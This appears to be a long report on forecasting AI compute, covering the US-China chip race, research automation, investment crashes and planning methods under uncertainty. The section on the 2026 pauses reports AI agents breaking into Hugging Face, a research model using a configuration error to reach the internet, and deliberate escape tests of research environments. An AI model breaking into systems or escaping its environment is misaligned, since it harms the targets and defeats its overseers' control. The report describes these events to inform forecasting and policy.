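The effect of an export control can also take years to appear. Before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. A forecaster who looked only at Huawei's output in 2025 might have concluded that the restrictions had failed, although much of that output used stockpiled memory.

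Enforcement is hard to observe, let alone predict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Extra enforcement officers or a new smuggling route could change these flows within months.

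Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. If defects occur at random with density D, a chip of area A has a yield of about

yield = e^(−D × A)

A given defect density therefore reduces the yield of large chips much more. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12% for an 800 mm² AI chip. If the phone chip's yield rose to 80%, the same formula would give 27% for the AI chip, more than doubling the same factory's output of AI chips. Outsiders rarely know yields accurately enough to tell these two cases apart. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor chips in its AI products from 2030, which makes the problem worse because both layers must work. With yields of 70% and 12%, about half of the stacked phone chips would work but only about 1% of the stacked AI chips, before any losses in joining the layers.

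Power supply favours China. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a comparison of China and the United States by JPMorganChase's research centre, says China's energy advantage is growing. For now, cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, so matching the United States' 14 million H100 equivalents with similar chips would take about 30 gigawatts. If China solved its chip problem while American developers were still waiting for grid connections, power could determine which country's computing capacity grows faster.

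Copying mainly affects how many months Chinese models trail American ones. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Developers with so little compute have a strong reason to copy. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is even harder to forecast and would leave the compute ratio unchanged. Parrack warns that it could let a rival erase much of the American lead overnight.

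### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until then, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Even in an optimistic scenario, in which Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold in four years, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output didn't grow between 2028 and 2030, and Huawei's then rose 25% a year relative to Nvidia's, Huawei would match Nvidia between about 2038 and 2040. China would take longer to match the United States in installed compute, since the United States would still have the chips it bought earlier.

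Bloomberg Intelligence sounds much more optimistic about China. Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* reports its October 2026 forecast that China is in a position to lead the world in large language models by 2030 and will lead in eight of 17 strategic industries. But Bloomberg Intelligence also expects the most advanced American models to stay slightly ahead and China to still not be self-sufficient in chips. Adevărul's *SUA și China se apropie de paritate în domeniul inteligenței artificiale* quotes its conclusion that neither country is likely to gain an overall advantage. These claims are consistent if leading in language models means deploying them cheaply and widely, which Bloomberg Intelligence considers China's strength. In that case, the forecast hardly contradicts Epoch AI's, which is about chips.

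Forecasts disagree more clearly about the years after 2030. In the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one contributor gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and frontier AI. The contributor assumes that China might master extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chip features, and that power shortages will hold back the United States. So far only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Epoch AI expects no Chinese version until after 2030, so the two views are compatible until then.

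The AI Futures Project considers the 2030s less important because it expects the crucial period of AI development to be 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up. Anthropic also expects transformative AI by 2028. It describes one future in which tighter controls preserve the American lead and another in which China draws close because the US government fails to act. These conditional forecasts assume a date for transformative AI that many forecasters would dispute. If transformative AI arrives ten years later, Chinese chip production in the 2030s will matter a great deal.

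### Whether one ratio measures the right contest

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government priorities. If so, the compute ratio measures China's progress in a race it has partly chosen to avoid. Chinese developers also compete on low cost and in robotics, and Al Bayan reports that China already leads in making humanoid robots.

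However, developers also need compute for most of these other contests, for example to run the models that control robots or serve cheap chatbots. RAND argues that China's shortage of compute limits how widely it can deploy AI, how many approaches it can try and what it can offer customers abroad. Parrack similarly argues that, with models of equal quality, nine times the compute could run about nine times as many AI workers. Cheap models also don't seem to have brought commercial success yet, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

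How much the compute ratio between rivals matters depends on how much compute useful applications need. If small, efficient models are good enough for factories and offices, nine times the compute brings much less than nine times the benefit. The ratio is close to the right measure if the most valuable work needs long computation by large models. A forecast of national advantage should include the share of AI use in each country and the cost of a given task, as well as compute.

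### The missile gap of 1957–1961

During the Cold War, the United States badly misjudged a rival's position in a technology race. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. US intelligence agencies then forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have, and published these forecasts internally in joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates, which are now declassified.

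| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at present |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four operational launchers for these missiles. The agencies' figure of 500, produced only three years earlier, was more than 100 times too high. Even the corrected estimate of September 1961 was several times too high.

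The August 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders wanted to. They decided against it because the first Soviet missile, the R-7, was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed expensive, exposed launch sites. They built very few and waited for a better design. American analysts knew much about Soviet factories but little about this decision.

They also lacked the evidence to correct the error. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over it ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. If the photographs showed no missile bases, that could mean either that there were none or that the planes had not flown over them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the second interpretation by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the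 highest estimates, and politicians campaigned on the gap. Satellite photographs, available from August 1960, eventually covered enough territory to show that the bases did not exist.

Forecasts of AI compute can repeat the mistake of confusing what a rival could build with what it will choose to build. A calculation of how many chips Huawei could make from its memory supply doesn't predict how many it will make, or whether Chinese companies will use them for frontier training. Nor do announcements of American data centres that companies haven't paid for predict how many will be built. Failure to find smuggled chips is weak evidence that they aren't there, as it was with the missing missile bases. Some people who describe the gap also have an interest in its size, as the Air Force did.

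But outsiders can check much more today. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Customs records show some of the chip trade, and anyone can test a published model. Epoch AI can also start from existing factories and known shortages, whereas the missile forecasters had to project a force that barely existed. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's 2026 output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. An error large enough to reverse the ranking is much less likely for current chip production than it was for missiles in 1958.

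The comparison is closer for the years after 2030, because forecasters have to guess whether China will develop machines it does not yet have and how much it will then choose to build. Software is harder to observe than missiles or chips. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot detect a more efficient training method or a stolen copy of a model.

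## Events that break the trend, and forecasts that change it

The calculations so far mostly assume that compute will keep growing through the same process as before, even if the rate changes. Four kinds of event could change that process: AI might speed up AI research, investment might collapse, something might cut off the chip supply, or developers and governments might deliberately slow down.

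### When AI speeds up AI research

AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, each chip achieves more, and companies have a stronger reason to buy chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They work out how strong the feedback would have to be:

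(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × research effort gained per index point × index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other quantities are in natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first ratio is 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

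So far the gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which implies a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). They would have had to be about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's use of such surveys because respondents rarely give calibrated answers. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

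Different inputs could change the conclusion. Tom Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. A twofold gain in productivity would give only 4%, still below the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

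Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measurements show AI taking over more of their work. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* the share was below 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026)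 shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

None of these figures measures how fast research is progressing. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck there.

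Tests by outsiders have been less impressive. Participants in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 improving an already optimised version, and The Decoder reports that they contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Progress may then come in spurts. If two procedures each use half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the run still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency less than doubles. In November, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable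 5.2, the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

The clearest early sign of an acceleration would be capabilities improving faster than growth in compute and research staff can explain. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. More detailed measurements might help. Epoch AI has divided AI research into over 60 tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings could show forecasters whether AI was moving from tasks that are easy to check, such as making code faster, to choosing what to investigate.

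### A collapse of investment

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers pay for their expansion mostly with investors' money rather than revenue. If investors lost confidence, the growth of compute could therefore slow even while demand for AI kept rising. Something similar happened to telecommunications networks around 2000.

In the late 1990s, the telecommunications company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.6-fold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated in 1998 that it was doubling only once a year by then. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate and 16-fold at the estimated rate.

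American telecommunications companies roughly doubled their annual capital expenditure between 1996 and 2000, to more than $100 billion, and borrowed much of the money. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products. New equipment let each optical fibre carry many more signals, so capacity grew faster than spending. By 2003 the telecommunications companies had cut their capital expenditure by about half. Some estimates from the time suggest that less than 5% of the long-distance fibre was in use.

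Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide cable network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after its auditors had uncovered a huge accounting fraud. The cables remained in place, and their new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid so little for it. Traffic kept growing throughout the crash, so a traffic forecast would have been barely affected, but a spending forecast would have been wrong by a factor of two or more.

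An AI crash would probably leave less of lasting value than the telecom crash did, because fibre can last for decades, far longer than servers. The buildings and power connections might be worth more to a later buyer than the chips. Early signs of a crash would include empty data centres, suppliers lending heavily to their customers, chip rents falling faster than price-performance improves, and more companies' bonds yielding as much as CoreWeave's.

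### A shock to chip supply

TSMC makes most leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop production within days. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so installed compute would at first level off. If it had been growing 2.5-fold a year, one year without new chips would leave it at 40% of its expected level, and it would stay at 40% even if growth then resumed at the old rate. Losing the factories would be far worse, because replacing them would take years.

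If a blockade or earthquake disrupted chip production in Taiwan, the United States would lose more new compute than China, because Nvidia depends on TSMC while Huawei relies mainly on Chinese factories for its processors. The American lead in installed compute would remain large but would stop widening. Longer delivery times, rising shipping insurance and stockpiling by chip buyers could give some warning of a blockade, but not of an earthquake.

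### The pauses and talks of 2026

In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times'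 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses but had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 25-day delay lowers it by about 10% on any given date, well within the yearly noise in the earlier error formula. Both pauses affected the use of chips but not their purchase. A much longer pause of this kind could leave a developer with spare capacity for an unusually large run afterwards, so compute might return to its old trend.

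Some leading figures in the industry wanted a broader slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that President Trump responded by calling fears about AI "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said companies would pace development safely on their own, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators. How much one company can slow down alone depends on how its rivals respond.

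In late September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announced terms do not limit training runs or chips. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which planned the next exchange for November or earlier. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely use of the channel would be to report an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described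 the dialogue as established. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

By December 2026, none of this had produced a slowdown that outsiders could measure. OpenAI had resumed training, OpenAI and Anthropic both had newer models, and companies were planning to spend more in 2027. Local opposition may have stopped more construction than the developers' pauses did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the last three years totalled $85 billion, about a tenth of what five US companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. Early signs of a larger slowdown would be legal limits on training runs, inspectors in data centres or cancelled chip orders.

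### Giving such events a probability

None of the compute forecasts from 2020 to 2022 discussed earlier appears to have included an explicit probability for any of these four events. Cotra's spending forecast assumed continued excitement, and Epoch AI's weights covered only the speed of hardware progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament may have had a crash in mind when they forecast low spending, but a median doesn't show how likely they thought it was. By August 2025, forecasters were considering at least the first event. In a METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

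The table shows one way to include such events in a forecast. All the numbers are invented. Installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 2026, and each break except the chip shock changes that rate from 2028.

| Case | Probability | Growth from 2026 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 50% | 98-fold |
| AI speeds up research, and compute grows 3.5-fold a year | 10% | 268-fold |
| Investment collapses, and compute grows 1.3-fold a year | 25% | 14-fold |
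| One year without new chips | 10% | 39-fold |
| Governments agree to stop adding chips | 5% | 6-fold |

The median forecast is 98-fold growth, the same as it would be if no break were possible. Yet there is a 40% chance that compute will grow less than 40-fold. Someone deciding how many power stations to build would need to know this, and could not learn it from the median alone.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

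Some forecasts influence the events they describe, and the semiconductor industry used this effect deliberately. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and test equipment, and a supplier that is ready years before the others has nobody to sell to. In the 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap of what each technology would have to achieve, and when, for chips to keep improving at the pace of Moore's law. Later editions were international. Red cells in the tables marked requirements nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see which problems were urgent. Companies tried to beat the published dates, and new editions made some of those dates earlier.

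Gordon Moore, whose 1965 forecast became Moore's law, later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The long record of improving price-performance therefore partly reflects coordination among many companies, but a shared target cannot remove physical or financial limits. The last edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap appeared in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford the most advanced factories. The trend's reliance on coordination is another reason for caution about extending it to 2050.

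Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. If companies order more generators because Epoch AI expects power to be the first limit on training runs, the power shortage may never come. The forecast would then look wrong even though it had been useful. A warning of a crash could prevent one by making lenders careful early enough, or cause one by frightening them.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle allow for readers' reactions to a forecast. In an invented example, a widely read forecaster publishes a probability p that AI spending will fall next year, and lenders' reactions make the true probability 0.2 + 0.5p. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the true probability is 30%. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct after publication, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If lenders reacted more strongly, more than one forecast could be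 correct, such as a low probability that keeps them calm and a high one that makes them panic. In practice, forecasters rarely know how readers will react.

### The race with China as an argument for policy

Transformer argued in 2026 that the story of an AI race with China could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that AI companies promote it because it helps them win contracts, funding and looser regulation. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said the bill would let China take the lead.

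Transformer also disputes the premise that China and America are in a race. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute. Talk of a race can still strengthen the people in both countries who want one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that America's declared goal of "global dominance" in AI made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

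Critics of this account can reply that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from describing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's best model at 1,503 and Alibaba's at 1,449 in March 2026, based on a site where users compare models' answers. With that gap, users would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58% of the time. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Transformer itself concedes that some people who warn of a race have legitimate concerns, and that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

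Close scores are good evidence that Chinese companies compete with American ones, but they don't show that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Inferring a race from them would be similar to the mistake the missile-gap analysts made. A policy document that doesn't mention AGI is also weak evidence that the government isn't racing, because its plans can change, perhaps in response to American ones. A Chinese state project that gathered most of the country's advanced chips in one place would be much stronger evidence of a race.

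### How much an interested forecaster's word is worth

A company's interest in a claim matters because the company might make the claim even if it were false. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research is about to accelerate. A developer would announce an acceleration with 90% probability if one were coming and 60% if not, so its announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 39%. An independent tester would report an acceleration with 80% probability if one were coming and 20% if not, so the tester's report alone should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

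OpenAI says it built an automated research intern, but Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The claim may still be true, but it should count for less until outsiders can repeat the measurements. OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped their test environments deserves more weight because it was embarrassing. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to judge because slower development could reduce Anthropic's revenue, but regulation might burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

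Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic. But the article criticises ideas that organisations with the same funder helped to spread in Washington, so bias in the funder's favour is a less likely explanation for the article's conclusions.

In the telecommunications boom, both sides of the dispute over traffic growth worked for companies with a stake in it, since Odlyzko's employer, AT&T, competed with WorldCom. But Coffman and Odlyzko published their data and explained how they had estimated growth, so investors could have checked their figure in 1998, but not WorldCom's claim.

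## Choosing a strategy when the length of the race is unknown

Companies and governments have to commit money to a compute race before they know how long it will last. In an invented example, a planner thinks the race will either end by 2032 or last until 2050, and can choose among three strategies. To sprint is to buy as many chips as possible now and train the largest models. To endure is to put most of the money into power supply, chip research and staff. A staged plan commits the money in steps, with a review before each one. The table shows what each strategy is worth to the planner, in arbitrary units.

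| Strategy | Race ends by 2032 | Race lasts until 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 |
| Endure | 4 | 9 |
| Staged | 7 | 7 |

### Expected value and regret

If the chance of a short race is p, the expected values are

sprint: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

endure: 4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p

staged: 7

Endure is the best choice if p, the chance of a short race, is below 40%, and sprint is best if p is above 62.5%. Between those values, the staged plan has the highest expected value. The hazard rates discussed earlier support different strategies. If we leave out races that end between 2033 and 2049, a hazard of 8% a year makes p 74%, which favors sprint. A hazard of 4% makes it 37%, which favors endure, and a hazard that could be either 2% or 14% makes it 52%, which favors the staged plan.

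A planner who can't settle on a value for p can use minimax regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. A strategy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result available in that future. The planner finds each strategy's largest regret across the possible futures and chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Strategy | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
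|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Endure | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Staged | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The staged plan is again the best choice, this time without any estimate of p. But suppose the reviews cause so much delay that the staged plan pays only 5 in either case. Sprint and endure have the same expected value, about 6.3, when p is 54%, and at any other p the better of the two is worth more. The staged plan is therefore never the best choice on expected value. It still minimises maximum regret, because its largest regret is 5, while those of the other two strategies are 6 and 7.

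The two rules therefore disagree for every value of p if the staged plan is worth between 4 and 6.3. If it is worth more than 6.3, they agree for some values of p, and if it is worth less than 4, neither rule favours it. The choice of rule matters most when the staged plan is mediocre and the planner has some idea of the odds. With a 10% chance of a short race, endure is worth 8.5 on average, so a planner who chose a staged plan worth 5 would give up 3.5 to guard against an unlikely regret. Minimax regret is easier to defend when several ministries have to agree on a plan and their estimates of p differ widely.

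A planner with a mediocre compromise should also look for a better one before debating which decision rule to use. If the budget can be divided and payoffs scale with spending, putting 46% into sprint and the rest into endure yields about 6.8 in a short race and 5.8 in a long one, compared with 5 for the original compromise.

### What a better forecast is worth

A planner who knew how long the race would last could get 10 by sprinting or 9 by enduring. At even odds, these average 9.5, compared with 7 for the original staged plan, so knowing the length is worth 2.5.

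Real forecasts are worth less than a perfect one. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the race is short or long, would raise the average result by 1.2, to 8.2. One that is right 60% of the time is better than chance but worth nothing for this decision, because it moves the chance of a short race from 50% to either 60% or 40%, and at both values the staged plan is still at least as good as the alternatives.

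*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review RAND published in April, gives a related reason why officials have made little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. The review recommends conditional questions, such as how a capability forecast would change under a different level of investment. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it.

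### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on a model, on probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. The goal is to find a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best.

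The method requires a list of possible actions, a list of uncertainties outside the planner's control, one or more measures of success, and a computer model that links them. The analysis then proceeds in steps:

1. The computer combines many values of the uncertainties with each strategy to produce hundreds or even millions of scenarios.
2. It calculates the regret of each strategy in each future, separately for each measure of success.
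3. The analysts choose a strategy whose regret is small in most futures.
4. The computer searches for futures in which that strategy fails.
5. The analysts change the strategy to deal with those failures and repeat the search.
6. When they can't improve it further, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another strategy to be a better choice.

Lempert and his co-authors tried this on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. Policies with a fixed level of effort failed in many futures. A policy with a ten-year target for pollution did better, but was far too expensive when the economy grew quickly and clean technology improved slowly. They then added a safety valve, which relaxed the target if the yearly cost exceeded 1% of GDP. This policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 sampled futures.

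The final step was to compare the safety valve with the policy that did best in those 51 futures. The alternative would have lower expected regret only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Their combined probability would then be almost a fifth, compared with 2% if all futures were equally likely. The analysis therefore gives a planner a strategy, a description of the futures in which it fails, and an estimate of how likely those futures must be to justify abandoning it.

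The method's results depend on the model. In the worst future for the safety valve strategy, pollution caused waves of epidemics, and the model included no public health policy that could have limited the deaths. A model of the compute race would have to link chip supply, power, investment and AI capabilities, and the record of compute forecasts gives little reason to trust any single version of those links. Analysts can try several versions, but if all of them leave out a collapse in investment, for example, the search can't identify strategies that would fail in one.

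### Whether robust methods hide probabilities

Robust methods don't require probabilities at the start, but the choice of scenarios can have the same effect as assigning them. Suppose the planner adds a third scenario, in which the race ends in 2028 and slow builders get very little. Sprint scores 10, endure 1 and staged 2. The largest regrets are then 7 for sprint, 9 for endure and 8 for staged, so sprinting becomes the minimax regret choice. The new scenario changes the decision even though nobody has stated how likely it is, and leaving it out had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

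Counting scenarios causes a similar problem. Suppose analysts believe that compute will double every one to four years, or grow by a factor of 1.19 to 2 a year. If they space their scenarios evenly by growth factor, compute grows faster than 1.5-fold a year in 62% of them. If they space them evenly by doubling time, it does so in only 24%. A claim that a strategy works in most scenarios may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

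Lempert and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely extremes and that people in a group can manipulate it by lying about their expectations. They respond with the final step of the method, which calculates how likely a case must be to change which strategy is better. In the example, with the two original cases considered equally likely, sprint has a higher expected value than the staged plan only if the chance of a 2028 ending exceeds about 11%. The planner then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, rather than estimate a full set of probabilities.

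This is a good answer for scenarios that the analysts have included, and they can repeat the calculation with different weights to see whether the even spacing mattered. It does not help with events that nobody thought of. Lempert and his co-authors asked colleagues to invent surprises that might defeat the safety valve, including a global epidemic and a sudden technological advance, and found that these hardly changed the result. But colleagues at the same institution may overlook the same things.

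### Adaptive pathways

A staged plan needs rules for what to do at each stage. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for developing them and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. Planners first define success in measurable terms, such as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. They then list possible actions and use scenarios that unfold year by year to estimate when each action would stop being good enough. This "sell-by date" only has to be roughly right, for example about 50 years from now, with a range of 40 to 60.

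The planners then draw a map like that of an underground railway. Each line is an action, and stations show where it stops working and which other lines are still available. The map helps them find actions that leave many other actions available. In the Dutch case, the existing plan would probably meet its targets for about 30 years, and improvements would add about ten more. Letting the level of a large lake rise with the sea would prevent floods and store more fresh water. Large pumps would also prevent floods, but they would keep the lake at its old level, so the planners could not store more water by raising it.

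The last part of the plan is a monitoring system. Haasnoot and her co-authors use "signpost" for the information that planners track and "trigger" for the value at which they act. The responses to reaching a trigger range from small corrections to a reassessment of the whole plan. The method produces a list of things to do now, a list of options to keep open, and the signposts for choosing among those options.

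Adaptive plans fail when conditions change faster than planners can respond. Suppose a company's power needs double every year and new supply takes three years to build. The company must order more while it uses only an eighth of its present supply, long before a shortage is visible. The Dutch sell-by dates also assume that climate and the economy change at a steady pace, which would be a poor assumption for AI investment. Lempert and colleagues add that people can call a plan adaptive to excuse postponing hard choices.

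Triggers can also fail because nobody acts on them. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached other once-remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. They are wary of "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances. They still recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. These recommendations are compatible if planners commit to a review by a fixed date when a trigger is met and leave the response open.

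### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) deals with investments that a company can postpone but cannot undo. Once the company invests, it can no longer wait for more information. It should therefore invest only if the project is worth more than its cost by at least the value of the option to wait.

In the example, suppose the planner could do nothing until the length of the race became clear and then choose sprint or endure, but would lose c by starting late. At even odds, waiting is worth 9.5 − c, so it beats the staged plan if c is less than 2.5, the value of perfect knowledge. If the planner could only learn enough to be right 80% of the time, waiting would be worthwhile only if c were below 1.2. Waiting has no value if the planner could switch from sprint to endure at any time without loss.

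For a project whose value fluctuates randomly, Dixit and Pindyck derive the value V* at which a company should invest:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Here, I is the cost of the project, r is the interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and δ is the income lost by waiting a year, as a share of that value. The table uses r = 4%, and the other inputs are illustrative.

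| Volatility (σ) | Income lost by waiting (δ) | Value needed per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | $2.00 |
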